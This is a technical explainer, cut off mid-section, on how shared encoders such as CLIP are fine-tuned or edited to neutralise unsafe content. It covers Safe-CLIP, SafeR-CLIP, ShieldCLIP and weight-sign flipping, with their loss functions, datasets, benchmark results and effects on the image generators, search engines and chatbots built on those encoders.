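# Safety changes to shared encoders such as CLIP, and their effects on the systems built on them

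## What is a shared encoder, and how do other systems depend on it?

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a text into a vector, a list of numbers that other systems use as input. The vector for one input is its embedding, and the space of all such vectors is the embedding space. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Search engines, image generators, chatbots and classifiers reuse it. These systems are "downstream" of the encoder, which is "upstream" of them.

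OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures and captions from the web, where violent, pornographic and hateful material is common. Researchers have therefore tried to make the encoder itself safer, for instance by training it to treat an unsafe caption like a similar harmless one. Developers can then use the changed encoder as a drop-in replacement in many existing systems, meaning that they don't have to retrain the other parts. But those systems also inherit the change's other effects on the encoder. A search engine, for example, might stop finding some harmless photographs. Any effect on a downstream system other than the intended one is called a spillover.

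### How CLIP works

To build CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for texts that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and included at most 20,000 pairs for each. At first they trained a network to predict each caption word for word, but it learned to recognise objects slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption.

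CLIP compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity of each image to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch. For a batch of $N$ pairs with image embeddings $v_i$ and text embeddings $t_i$, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is

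$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(t_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(t_i,v_j)/\tau}}\right]$$

This is the two-way form of a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all $N$ captions, and the second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07, let training adjust it, and capped the scaling factor $1/\tau$ at 100. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so a model that guessed at random would have a loss of $\log 32{,}768$, or about 10.4.

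This formula does not distinguish good content from bad, so it pulls together a degrading caption and the picture next to it on a web page just as it does "a bowl of fruit" and its photograph.

The trained model can label images without being trained for that particular labelling task, which is known as zero-shot classification. For example, the model might choose between the class names "dog", "cat" and "truck" for a photograph of a dog. The text encoder turns "A photo of a dog.", "A photo of a cat." and "A photo of a truck." into three embeddings, and the image encoder turns the photograph into one. Suppose the cosine similarities between the photograph's embedding and the three text embeddings are 0.26, 0.24 and 0.18 (invented but realistic numbers). Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives 26, 24 and 18. The softmax function, which takes the exponential of each number and divides it by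 the sum of all three, converts these into probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.03%, so the label is "dog". A small drop in similarity can change the label even when its probability is high. If a change to the text encoder lowered the first similarity from 0.26 to 0.23, the label would become "cat", with a probability of 73%.

With this method, CLIP correctly labelled 76.2% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without using any of its 1.28 million training examples. Radford and colleagues report that accuracy depended on the wording of the labels. Putting "A photo of a" before each class name raised it by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings raised it by another 3.5.

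### What other systems take from the encoder

Zero-shot classification and image search compare CLIP's final embeddings, as its training did. A search engine embeds the user's query and ranks pictures by their similarity to it. Developers also use this comparison to clean training data. The pipeline in Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) discards image-caption pairs with low CLIP similarity, although the finished image generator contains no CLIP text encoder.

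The operator of a large search engine computes the embedding of every picture once and stores it in an index, so that only the query needs encoding at search time. If the operator changes the encoder without recomputing the index, queries encoded by the new encoder are compared with vectors from the old one.

Other developers train their own classifier on CLIP's output. They embed labelled examples, then fit a simple model, often a logistic regression, to separate the classes. Training leaves the encoder unchanged, or "frozen", and fits the classifier's weights to the embeddings that this particular encoder produced.

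Image generators use vectors from inside the encoder. CLIP's text encoder computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), but its training compares only one summary vector, taken from the end of the text, with images. Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator released in 2022, uses the whole sequence of token vectors instead. According to *DiT-Reward* (2026), its successor Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large receives token vectors from two CLIP text encoders and a third text encoder, T5-XXL, along with the two CLIP summary vectors as a global signal. All three encoders are frozen. A safety change that corrects only the summary vector may therefore miss much of what a generator uses.

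It is less clear how much of this information affects the image. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each token's vector with the average of its vectors at the same position in unrelated sentences. This removed the prompt's context and kept only word meaning and order. Three recent generators still produced images about as good as those from the full embeddings. Word-level vectors are therefore enough for most images, and a safety change that moves a single word's vector can probably alter every image whose prompt contains that word. Generators may still use context when they have it, and the experiment did not include Stable Diffusion v1.4.

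Chatbots that accept pictures use the image encoder in a similar way. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each one. A small trained network called the projector converts these vectors into the language model's format, and the language model processes them alongside the words of the question. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes how LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, connects CLIP to a language model this way. In a newer set-up from *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the encoder produces 729 vectors for each tile of 384 by 384 pixels, and a compression step reduces them to 243 before they reach the projector.

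Because the projector has to fit the encoder, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had to train 210 separate systems to combine 70 image encoders with three language models in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They kept the encoder frozen and trained the projector first, then the projector and the language model together. An encoder's accuracy with a simple trained classifier only moderately predicted how well the resulting chatbot performed, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match). A safety change that leaves classification intact could still harm a chatbot, so each kind of use needs its own test.

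Swapping an encoder is technically easy. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) notes that the text encoders of FLUX.1, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, come as separate files from the generator's own weights. In an experiment unrelated to safety, a change trained with one generator's encoder also worked in other generators, though less well. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, trained an add-on for the T5-XXL encoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to give a short prompt the same effect as a longer version written by a language model. They then put the add-on, unchanged, into two larger generators with the same encoder. On prompts that only needed more detail, it kept 88% and 73% of the benefit of rewriting, compared with 110% in the original generator. On prompts that required inference, it kept 34% and 36%, compared with 41%.

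### What "safety" means in this research

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi et al., 2023) traces the problem to CLIP's training data. Developers gather billions of items without checking them by hand, and automatic filters miss some of the unsafe ones. As a result, CLIP maps an unsafe prompt to a region of its embedding space that leads a generator to produce an unsafe image, or a search engine to return an unsafe result.

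Harmless prompts can also produce harmful images. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) used I2P, a collection of about 4,700 real prompts from the web. One language model classed 12.1% of the prompts as harmful and another classed 22.4%, yet image classifiers flagged 38.1% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion v1.4 made from them. The encoder may not explain the whole gap, because Stable Diffusion's training images also came from the web and the classifiers make mistakes.

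"Unsafe" usually means NSFW ("not safe for work"), which this research defines by a list of categories. The Safe-CLIP list has twenty. Five concern sex and the body (sexual content, nudity, obscene gestures, blood and bodily fluids) and five concern crime (theft, vandalism, weapons, drug use and illegal activity). The other ten are violence, brutality, cruelty, abuse, harassment, humiliation, hate, harm, suffering and suicide. The ShieldCLIP list adds discrimination, extremist ideologies, slurs, body shaming, mental health issues, shocking content, vulgar humour and substance abuse. ShieldCLIP considers a closed definition of safety infeasible and treats the categories as stand-ins. They are broad enough to include harmless material, such as surgical photographs that show blood, museum displays of weapons and clinic leaflets about mental health.

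Debiasing and robustness training also count as safety changes. Debiasing weakens associations such as those between gender and occupation. Robustness training protects the encoder against adversarial images, in which an attacker has slightly altered the pixels so that the encoder mistakes one thing for another.

Researchers measure the results of all this with a few standard quantities:

- Recall at 1 is the share of search queries for which the correct match comes first in the ranking.
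- FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far the overall statistics of a set of generated images lie from those of real images, and lower is better.
- CLIPScore is the similarity that a CLIP model assigns to an image and its prompt, and higher is better.
- The harmful-output rate is the share of a system's outputs that a safety classifier flags, such as the 38.1% for Stable Diffusion v1.4.

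Many of the changed encoders were fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. Training updates only the thin matrices. ShieldCLIP uses a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 16. At that rank, a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix needs 32,768 trainable numbers instead of about a million.

### Which encoders current systems use

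Most safety experiments use ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP from 2021. The name refers to its image encoder, a large Vision Transformer that cuts images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, but it also covers the text encoder trained alongside it. The model is convenient to study because Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses its text encoder and LLaVA uses its image encoder. Newer image generators have been moving away from CLIP, first by adding Google's T5 language model and then by replacing CLIP with much larger language models.

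Developers give several reasons for the move. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) favours a model that handles both text and pictures because its language and visual spaces already match and because image editing requires pictures as input. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) cites world knowledge and a better grasp of context. *Lens* (2026) reports, as one benefit, that a generator trained only on English captions could also follow prompts in other languages.

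| Image generator | Text encoder | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 (2022) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Poppi and colleagues, *Safe-CLIP* |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | CLIP ViT-L/14 and the larger ViT-bigG/14 | Poppi and colleagues, *ShieldCLIP* |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | the same two sizes of CLIP, and T5-XXL | *DiT-Reward* |
| FLUX.1 (2024) | T5-XXL, and the summary vector of CLIP ViT-L/14 | Spingarn and colleagues |
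| Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL | *Qwen-Image Technical Report* |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | Mistral-3 24B | Black Forest Labs |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B (2026) | Qwen3-8B | Abdulrahman and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 (2026) | Qwen3-VL | *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |
| Lens (2026) | GPT-OSS | *Lens* |

Newer systems also share encoders. Qwen2.5-VL is a chatbot model that also serves as the text encoder for Qwen-Image. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes another generator that uses it the same way. A change to Qwen2.5-VL could therefore spread to other systems, much as a change to CLIP does. But methods that rely on a matching pair of image and text encoders cannot be applied to it directly.

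Models that take pictures as input have stayed closer to CLIP. Many now use Google DeepMind's SigLIP, which trains on the same kind of image-text pairs as CLIP but with a different loss. Google's Gemma 3 has an encoder of this type, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) uses its own encoder, trained contrastively on about 300 million pairs. Some of those pairs came from web-scraped collections, so the original source of unsafe associations remains.

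These developers often modify the encoder. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes starting from the published SigLIP 2 weights and training them further. A safety-tuned copy of the public SigLIP 2 would therefore probably not work as a drop-in replacement in Qwen3-VL, and anyone who wanted a safer Qwen3-VL would have to change the encoder already inside it.

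## How is an encoder fine-tuned to ignore unsafe content?

One way to make an encoder safer is to remove unsafe material from the training data and retrain from scratch. This is expensive, and filtering has not worked well so far. In their work on Safe-CLIP, Poppi and colleagues tested a CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B, a web collection already filtered for NSFW content. They used unsafe captions to search a mixture of safe and unsafe images. The model ranked the matching safe image first for 1.6% of the captions, compared with 2.0% for OpenAI's CLIP.

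Researchers have therefore fine-tuned existing encoders, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In their main technique, redirection, they train the encoder to give an unsafe input the embedding of a similar safe input. Safe-CLIP was the first method to do this for CLIP. An early version of the paper, *Removing NSFW Concepts from Vision-and-Language Models* (2023), covered search and image generation, and the version Poppi and colleagues published in 2024 added chatbots. Two later methods, SafeR-CLIP and ShieldCLIP, keep the basic design but change the targets, losses and labels.

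For example, Safe-CLIP's training data pair the unsafe caption "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child" with the safe caption "A delicious looking bunt cake on a table next to ...".

### The target condition

Suppose a function $c$ could remove everything unsafe from a caption and leave the rest alone. Let $\mathcal{T}_0$ be the original text encoder and $\mathcal{T}$ the new one. For an unsafe caption $t^\star$, Safe-CLIP aims for

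$$\mathcal{T}(t^\star)\approx\mathcal{T}(c(t^\star))\approx\mathcal{T}_0(c(t^\star))$$

where $\approx$ means a high cosine similarity. The first half means that the new encoder ignores the unsafe part of the caption. The second half means that it agrees with the old encoder about the clean part, which is what makes a drop-in replacement possible. Stable Diffusion v1.4 learned to draw from the vectors of $\mathcal{T}_0$, so a new encoder has to produce vectors that the generator can still use. The same condition applies to the image encoder, with $\mathcal{V}$ and $\mathcal{V}_0$ in place of $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{T}_0$.

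For the gun caption, $c$ might return "A table next to a child". An image generator with an ideal encoder would then draw a child beside a table. It would not refuse the prompt, return a blank picture, or notify the user that the encoder had dropped anything.

Nobody has a reliable function $c$, so the encoder has to learn from pairs of unsafe inputs and their safe counterparts. How closely it can meet the condition depends on the quality of those pairs.

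### The ViSU data

Poppi and colleagues built a dataset called ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe) of 165,000 quadruplets, each containing a safe image, its caption, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image. The safe images and captions come from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. A language model rewrote each caption into an unsafe version, and an image generator made a matching image. To balance the data, the researchers picked one of twenty NSFW categories at random for each caption.

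They used synthetic images because no existing dataset paired safe and unsafe items in this way, and because generated images don't depict real victims. They released only the text, and only to verified researchers who apply for it.

The target condition starts with an unsafe caption and removes the unsafe part, while ViSU starts with a safe caption and has a language model add something unsafe. If the model also changes other details, the original caption is no longer a cleaned version of the new one. In the gun caption, for example, the model replaced the cake with a gun but also replaced the fruit with a child. The correct target would keep the child, who is missing from the original cake caption.

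Twenty people checked 1,000 of the quadruplets. They judged 89.6% of the supposedly unsafe captions and 73.2% of the supposedly unsafe images to be unsafe, and found the safe and unsafe captions coherent with each other in 82.8% of cases. Safe-CLIP's training does not adjust for harmless images labelled unsafe or for mismatched captions.

### Safe-CLIP's four losses

Before training starts, Safe-CLIP makes a frozen copy of each encoder. Every loss compares an embedding from an encoder in training with one from a frozen copy, which serves as a fixed target. Without fixed targets, training could bring the embeddings of an unsafe caption and a safe one together by moving the safe caption towards the unsafe one, instead of the reverse.

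Two of the losses are contrastive, like CLIP's original training loss. For two lists of embeddings $a$ and $b$ from a batch of $N$ examples, let $\mathrm{NCE}(a,b)$ be twice CLIP's loss, with the pairs $(a_i,b_i)$ in place of the image-caption pairs. It pulls each $a_i$ towards its partner $b_i$ and away from the other items in the batch, called negatives.

Let $v$ and $t$ be the safe images and captions, and $v^\star$ and $t^\star$ the unsafe ones. The two redirection losses are

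$$L_{\text{redir},1}=\mathrm{NCE}\big(\mathcal{T}(t^\star),\mathcal{V}_0(v)\big)+\mathrm{NCE}\big(\mathcal{V}(v^\star),\mathcal{T}_0(t)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{redir},2}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(\mathcal{T}(t_i^\star),\mathcal{T}_0(t_i)\big)+\cos\big(\mathcal{V}(v_i^\star),\mathcal{V}_0(v_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first works across text and images, pulling the gun caption towards the photograph of the cake and pushing it away from the other 127 photographs in the batch. The second works within text or within images, pulling the gun caption towards the cake caption and the generated picture of the gun towards the photograph of the cake, without pushing anything away.

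On their own, these losses would also disturb the encoder's treatment of safe inputs. Safe-CLIP therefore adds two preservation losses:

$$L_{\text{pres},1}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(\mathcal{T}(t_i),\mathcal{T}_0(t_i)\big)+\cos\big(\mathcal{V}(v_i),\mathcal{V}_0(v_i)\big)\Big]$$

$$L_{\text{pres},2}=\mathrm{NCE}\big(\mathcal{T}(t),\mathcal{V}_0(v)\big)+\mathrm{NCE}\big(\mathcal{V}(v),\mathcal{T}_0(t)\big)$$

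The first keeps the cake caption and the cake photograph where the original encoders put them. The second keeps them matched to each other.

| Loss | Embedding that training moves | Fixed target from a frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{redir},1}$ | unsafe caption | safe image |
| | unsafe image | safe caption |
| $L_{\text{redir},2}$ | unsafe caption | safe caption |
| | unsafe image | safe image |
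| $L_{\text{pres},1}$ | safe caption | the same caption |
| | safe image | the same image |
| $L_{\text{pres},2}$ | safe caption | its image |
| | safe image | its caption |

The total loss is a weighted sum of these four terms, all of which compare the final embeddings that CLIP uses for matching. They don't directly constrain the token vectors that Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses or the patch vectors that a chatbot uses, but training changes those vectors too because the same layers compute them.

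Poppi and colleagues trained both encoders with LoRA. The finished encoders are no larger than the originals, because they could add the trained matrices into the existing weights.

They also tested which losses matter, again using unsafe queries to search a mixture of safe and unsafe items. With only the preservation losses, an unsafe caption's safe image ranked first 1.6% of the time, slightly less often than with the original CLIP. Using all four losses raised this to 8.0%. When the queries were unsafe images and the targets were safe captions, the same change raised the rate from 6.1% to 19.1%. Removing the two cosine losses, $L_{\text{redir},2}$ and $L_{\text{pres},1}$, hardly affected the rate for unsafe captions (8.2%) but cut the rate for unsafe images to 13.7%.

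The score of 8.0% comes from a strict test, in which the encoder must pick one particular safe image from about 10,000 candidates, half of them unsafe. When the right image could appear anywhere in the top 20, the score was 58.0%, compared with 33.2% for the original CLIP. Faults in the data also affect the test. With a pair like the gun and the cake, an encoder that retrieved a photograph of a child at a table would be marked wrong.

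### How SafeR-CLIP chooses a closer target

Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues argue in *SafeR-CLIP* (2025, published at AAAI 2026) that an unsafe caption can have several good safe alternatives. Safe-CLIP uses only one, which is sometimes a poor match. In one pair they found, the unsafe caption describes a man robbing a cash register and the safe one describes a snowboarder in mid-air. SafeR-CLIP keeps the ViSU data and the preservation losses but changes the target, the negatives and the order of training.

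To find a better target, the researchers compare each unsafe caption with every safe caption in the dataset, using the frozen text encoder, and take the most similar one:

$$\hat{t}_i=t_{j^*},\qquad j^*=\arg\max_j\;\cos\big(\mathcal{T}_0(t_i^\star),\mathcal{T}_0(t_j)\big)$$

The photograph that belongs to $\hat{t}_i$ becomes the image target, $\hat{v}_i$. The search for these targets runs once, before training. For the gun caption, it returns "A kid sitting at a table with some food". This target keeps the child and the table, so the embedding can lose the gun but keep the rest of the scene. The match isn't perfect, since the gun caption never mentioned food, but it is much closer to what the ideal function $c$ would return.

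The change of negatives concerns the loss that compares captions with images. Let $s_i(x)=\cos(\mathcal{T}(t_i^\star),\mathcal{V}_0(x))$ be the similarity between unsafe caption $i$ and an image $x$. In Safe-CLIP, the part of the loss that ranks the photographs in a batch for each unsafe caption is

$$L_{\text{old}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_i(v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_i(v_j)/\tau}}$$

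SafeR-CLIP replaces it with

$$L_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(1+e^{s_i(v_i^\star)-s_i(\hat{v}_i)}\Big)$$

The old loss pushes the gun caption away from every other safe photograph in the batch, even one that would be a good alternative, such as a photograph of a child at a table. The new loss has only one negative, the unsafe picture $v_i^\star$ made for the same caption. It falls when the gun caption moves away from the picture of the gun and towards the photograph of the child with food. A matching loss trains the image encoder in the same way on the picture of the gun.

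$L_{\text{new}}$ is a contrastive loss with two candidates and a temperature of 1. Suppose the gun caption starts with a similarity of 0.28 to the unsafe picture and 0.16 to the safe photograph (invented numbers). Its loss is $\log(1+e^{0.12})$, or about 0.755. If training swaps the two similarities, the loss falls to $\log(1+e^{-0.12})$, or about 0.635. Because cosine similarities range from −1 to 1, the loss never reaches zero, and training can still lower it by widening the gap after the safe photograph has become the better match.

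SafeR-CLIP also sorts the pairs by how similar their captions are. It treats close pairs as easy, because the encoder needs to change little to redirect them, and distant pairs as hard. The first pass through the data uses only easy pairs, the second adds medium ones, and the remaining seven use all the pairs.

Yousaf and colleagues added the three changes one at a time to a Safe-CLIP model they had retrained with their own settings. On the ViSU test, the retrained Safe-CLIP ranked the right safe image first for 14.5% of unsafe captions. The new loss raised this to 28.0%, and the other two changes left it at 27.9%. Choosing the nearest caption did raise the score for unsafe images, from 22.1% to 25.0%. Average zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images rose with every change, from 52.2% to 56.4%, 58.6% and 60.2%. SafeR-CLIP's weights also ended up closer to those of the original CLIP than Safe-CLIP's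 did.

Choosing the target more loosely lowered the score for unsafe images. It fell from 24.6% to 21.6% when the target was the average of the two nearest safe examples, and to 19.4% with three. Many captions may have several acceptable alternatives, but their average is a less precise target than the best one.

The ViSU test can't fully measure the benefit of better targets, because it counts only the original partner as correct. Yousaf and colleagues therefore built a second test set, NSFWCaps, with 1,000 quadruplets. They started from NoCaps, a collection of captioned photographs with many objects that are rare or absent in COCO, and had a language model change only the details that affect safety. One safe caption describes a vase of white flowers on a table, and its unsafe version adds a handgun next to the vase. They used automatic classifiers to check that the new images were unsafe,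 and kept the pairs whose captions matched best. The average similarity between safe and unsafe captions, measured with a separate model, JINA-CLIP, is 0.81 in NSFWCaps and 0.62 in ViSU.

On these cleaner pairs, the difference between the methods is much larger. SafeR-CLIP ranked the right safe image first for 79.5% of unsafe captions, compared with 35.4% for Safe-CLIP and 3.8% for the original CLIP. For unsafe images, the scores were 72.3%, 47.1% and 7.9%. NSFWCaps has fewer candidates than the ViSU test, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, but all three encoders were tested on the same candidates. The approach also worked on SigLIP, a newer encoder that many chatbots use, where SafeR-CLIP scored 72.1% on unsafe captions and Safe-CLIP scored 46.7%.

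### How ShieldCLIP labels captions and images separately

Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP both treat every generated caption and image as unsafe, but this is often wrong. A caption about fraud may lead an image generator to draw an ordinary office, while a harmless caption about an operating room may produce a disturbing picture of surgery. If training still redirects the office picture, the encoder learns to encode ordinary offices incorrectly.

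ShieldCLIP, from September 2026, comes from many of the same researchers as Safe-CLIP. Poppi and colleagues built a new dataset for it, ViSUv2, with 195,000 quadruplets: 165,000 start from COCO and 30,000 from Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. The unsafe material covers 578 concepts in 28 categories. For each caption, the researchers chose a concept related to the scene, which should make mismatches like the gun and the cake less common.

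The main innovation is a separate safety label for every generated caption and every generated image. A language model labels the captions. Two classifiers label the images: NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which detects a broader range of disturbing content. An image counts as unsafe if either classifier flags it.

According to these labels, only 52.3% of the generated pairs were unsafe in both caption and image. Treating every generated item as unsafe, as earlier assumed, would have trained the encoder on at least one wrong label in each of the other 47.7%.

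The automatic labels contain errors. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and their majority verdict agreed with the automatic label for 86% of the captions and 81% of the images. If caption and image errors were independent, about 30% of these pairs had at least one label that the majority disagreed with. The sample drew equally from all four combinations of labels, which are not equally common in the dataset, so the overall error rate could be higher or lower. The 47.7% figure comes from the same labels, so it is also an estimate.

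ShieldCLIP uses a different objective for each combination:

| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of pairs | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 8.8% | keeps both in place and matched to each other |
| safe | unsafe | 8.4% | keeps the caption in place; moves the image towards the real image and the generated caption |
| unsafe | safe | 30.5% | keeps the image in place; moves the caption towards the real caption and the generated image |
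| unsafe | unsafe | 52.3% | moves each towards its real counterpart and keeps the two matched to each other |

"Real" here means the original safe caption and photograph. Training always preserves these, with the same kinds of losses as in Safe-CLIP, and it extends the same protection to generated items with a safe label. For unsafe items, ShieldCLIP keeps the cosine loss $L_{\text{redir},2}$. It drops $L_{\text{redir},1}$, which compared unsafe captions with the real photographs and unsafe images with the real captions. Two new contrastive losses take its place. With $\bar{t}$ and $\bar{v}$ for the generated captions and images, they are

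$$L_{\text{mix}}=\mathrm{NCE}\big(\mathcal{T}(\bar{t}_{\text{unsafe}}),\mathcal{V}_0(\bar{v}_{\text{safe}})\big)+\mathrm{NCE}\big(\mathcal{V}(\bar{v}_{\text{unsafe}}),\mathcal{T}_0(\bar{t}_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

$$L_{\text{coh}}=\mathrm{NCE}\big(\mathcal{T}(\bar{t}_{\text{unsafe}}),\mathcal{V}(\bar{v}_{\text{unsafe}})\big)$$

The first loss applies to pairs with one safe half and one unsafe half. A frozen encoder embeds the safe half, so only the unsafe half's embedding moves. The second loss applies when both halves are unsafe, and it is the only loss in the three methods that doesn't use a frozen encoder. Both embeddings are already moving towards their safe counterparts, and this loss keeps them together as they move.

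The gun caption would probably be labelled unsafe, so its treatment depends on the picture paired with it. If the picture shows a gun, ShieldCLIP moves the caption towards the cake caption and the picture towards the photograph of the cake, much as Safe-CLIP does. If the generator left out the gun and produced a picture of a child at a table, ShieldCLIP would leave the picture where it is and pull the caption towards both the cake caption and the picture, so the caption's embedding would keep some trace of the child. Safe-CLIP would instead move the harmless picture towards the photograph of the cake.

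ShieldCLIP determines which items to redirect and SafeR-CLIP determines their targets, so ShieldCLIP doesn't fix a badly matched pair. A developer could combine the two by using the nearest safe caption as ShieldCLIP's target, but Poppi and colleagues did not test this.

Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP were each trained on both datasets to separate the effect of the new data from that of the new objective. With the old method and the old data, 21.8% of the images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 made from the I2P prompts were harmful. The new objective alone lowered this to 7.4%, the new data alone to 8.1%, and the two together to 3.5%. But the new objective did worse when unsafe images from ViSUv2 were used as search queries. Safe-CLIP trained on the new data returned harmful captions 15.2% of the time, compared with 20.8% for ShieldCLIP.

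The separate labels account for part of the gain. When the researchers ignored them and treated every generated item as unsafe, the I2P rate was 6.7% instead of 3.5%. Treating only the mixed pairs as fully unsafe gave 6.2%, and removing $L_{\text{coh}}$ gave 6.0%.

The contrastive losses were essential, because the cosine losses pull each embedding towards its own target without ensuring that captions and images still match each other. With cosine losses alone, unsafe captions never retrieved a harmful image, but unsafe images always retrieved a harmful caption. The images that Stable Diffusion generated from ordinary prompts also had little to do with the text.

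Developers set the balance between redirection and preservation through the weights on the losses. ShieldCLIP weights $L_{\text{mix}}$ and $L_{\text{coh}}$ at 0.25 each, and the cosine redirection loss and the two groups of preservation losses at 0.1 each. Raising the weights on redirection and $L_{\text{mix}}$ to 0.5 and lowering the weight on $L_{\text{coh}}$ to 0.1 cut the rate of harmful images on the ViSUv2 prompts from 1.0% to 0.7%, but worsened the FID of ordinary images from 17.8 to 19.6. Putting more weight on preservation instead improved the FID to 15.1 but raised the harmful rate to 3.3%.

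## What other ways are there to make an encoder safer?

Besides redirection, researchers have edited an encoder's weights without training, kept unsafe content in a separate region of the embedding space, and retrained only the text encoder of an image generator. Developers can also filter the training data before training the encoder.

### Editing weights without training

D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation*, asked whether particular weights inside CLIP cause its unsafe matches. Their method, Unsafe Weights Manipulation (UWM), uses a small calibration set of safe and unsafe examples to find weights in an already trained encoder that are unusually active on the unsafe examples. It then reverses the sign of those weights, which leaves the encoder's size and format unchanged.

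The calibration set contains 400 ViSU quadruplets for each of the twenty NSFW categories. The researchers run the captions through the text encoder and the images through the image encoder, and record the activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, the weight $\theta_{ij}$ connects input node $i$ to output node $j$. If $\lVert z_i\rVert$ is the size of the activation at node $i$, the weight's score is

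$$\phi_{ij}=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert z_k\rVert\,|\theta_{kj}|\right)\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert z_i\rVert\,|\theta_{ik}|\right)$$

The first factor measures how much signal reaches node $j$, and the second measures how much leaves node $i$. A weight therefore scores highly when it connects two nodes that carry a lot of signal.

UWM averages this score over the unsafe examples to get $\Phi^{\text{uns}}_{ij}$ and over the safe ones to get $\Phi^{\text{sf}}_{ij}$. In both cases it divides by the standard deviation of the activation, so that steady signals count for more than erratic ones. It then takes the ratio

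$$\Phi_{ij}=\frac{\Phi^{\text{uns}}_{ij}}{\Phi^{\text{sf}}_{ij}}$$

A ratio of 3 means that the weight scores three times as high on unsafe content as on safe content. In the text encoder, UWM also multiplies the ratio by $|\theta_{ij}|$, which favours large weights.

Within each layer it edits, UWM selects the smallest set of weights $S$ whose scores add up to a share $\tau$ of the layer's total:

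$$\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\Phi_{ij}\;\ge\;\tau\sum_{i,j}\Phi_{ij}$$

It multiplies each selected weight $\theta_{ij}$ by $\alpha$ and leaves the others unchanged. D’Incà and colleagues set $\tau=0.02$ and $\alpha=-1$, which selects the highest-scoring weights in the layer, at most about 2% of the total, and reverses their signs. A weight that used to add to the next node's activation now subtracts the same amount. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 would delete the weights instead, as ordinary pruning does. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to −1 made the encoder steadily safer but worse at ordinary search.

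The method needs no training, but developers have to test which layers to edit. The researchers chose one type of layer in each encoder: the output projection of the attention blocks for text, and the second fully connected layer for images. Editing either fully connected layer of the text encoder reduced ordinary search accuracy to almost nothing. The best layers also varied between architectures, so a developer with a different encoder would have to repeat the tests.

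On the ViSU test, the right safe image ranked first for 2.1% of unsafe captions with the original CLIP, 3.5% with UWM and 7.9% with Safe-CLIP. This test partly measures search accuracy, so D'Incà and colleagues also ran a simpler one, comparing each unsafe caption with only its safe and unsafe images. The safe image was closer for 5.2% of captions with the original CLIP, 11.7% with UWM and 19.0% with Safe-CLIP. When each unsafe image was compared with its safe and unsafe captions, the safe caption was closer for 7.6%, 20.5% and 34.1% of images, respectively. With UWM, the unsafe match was still closer in most cases, but UWM kept more of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy than Safe-CLIP did.

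Yousaf and colleagues criticise UWM for offering limited gains in safety, and these results support that criticism. UWM may work best as a supplement to other methods. Applied to Safe-CLIP, it raised the share of unsafe images that matched the safe caption more closely than the unsafe one from 34.2% to 42.2%, though the corresponding share for unsafe captions fell from 19.0% to 18.5%. It also raised the share for unsafe images in SigLIP from 7.9% to 11.1%.

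### Keeping unsafe content in a separate region

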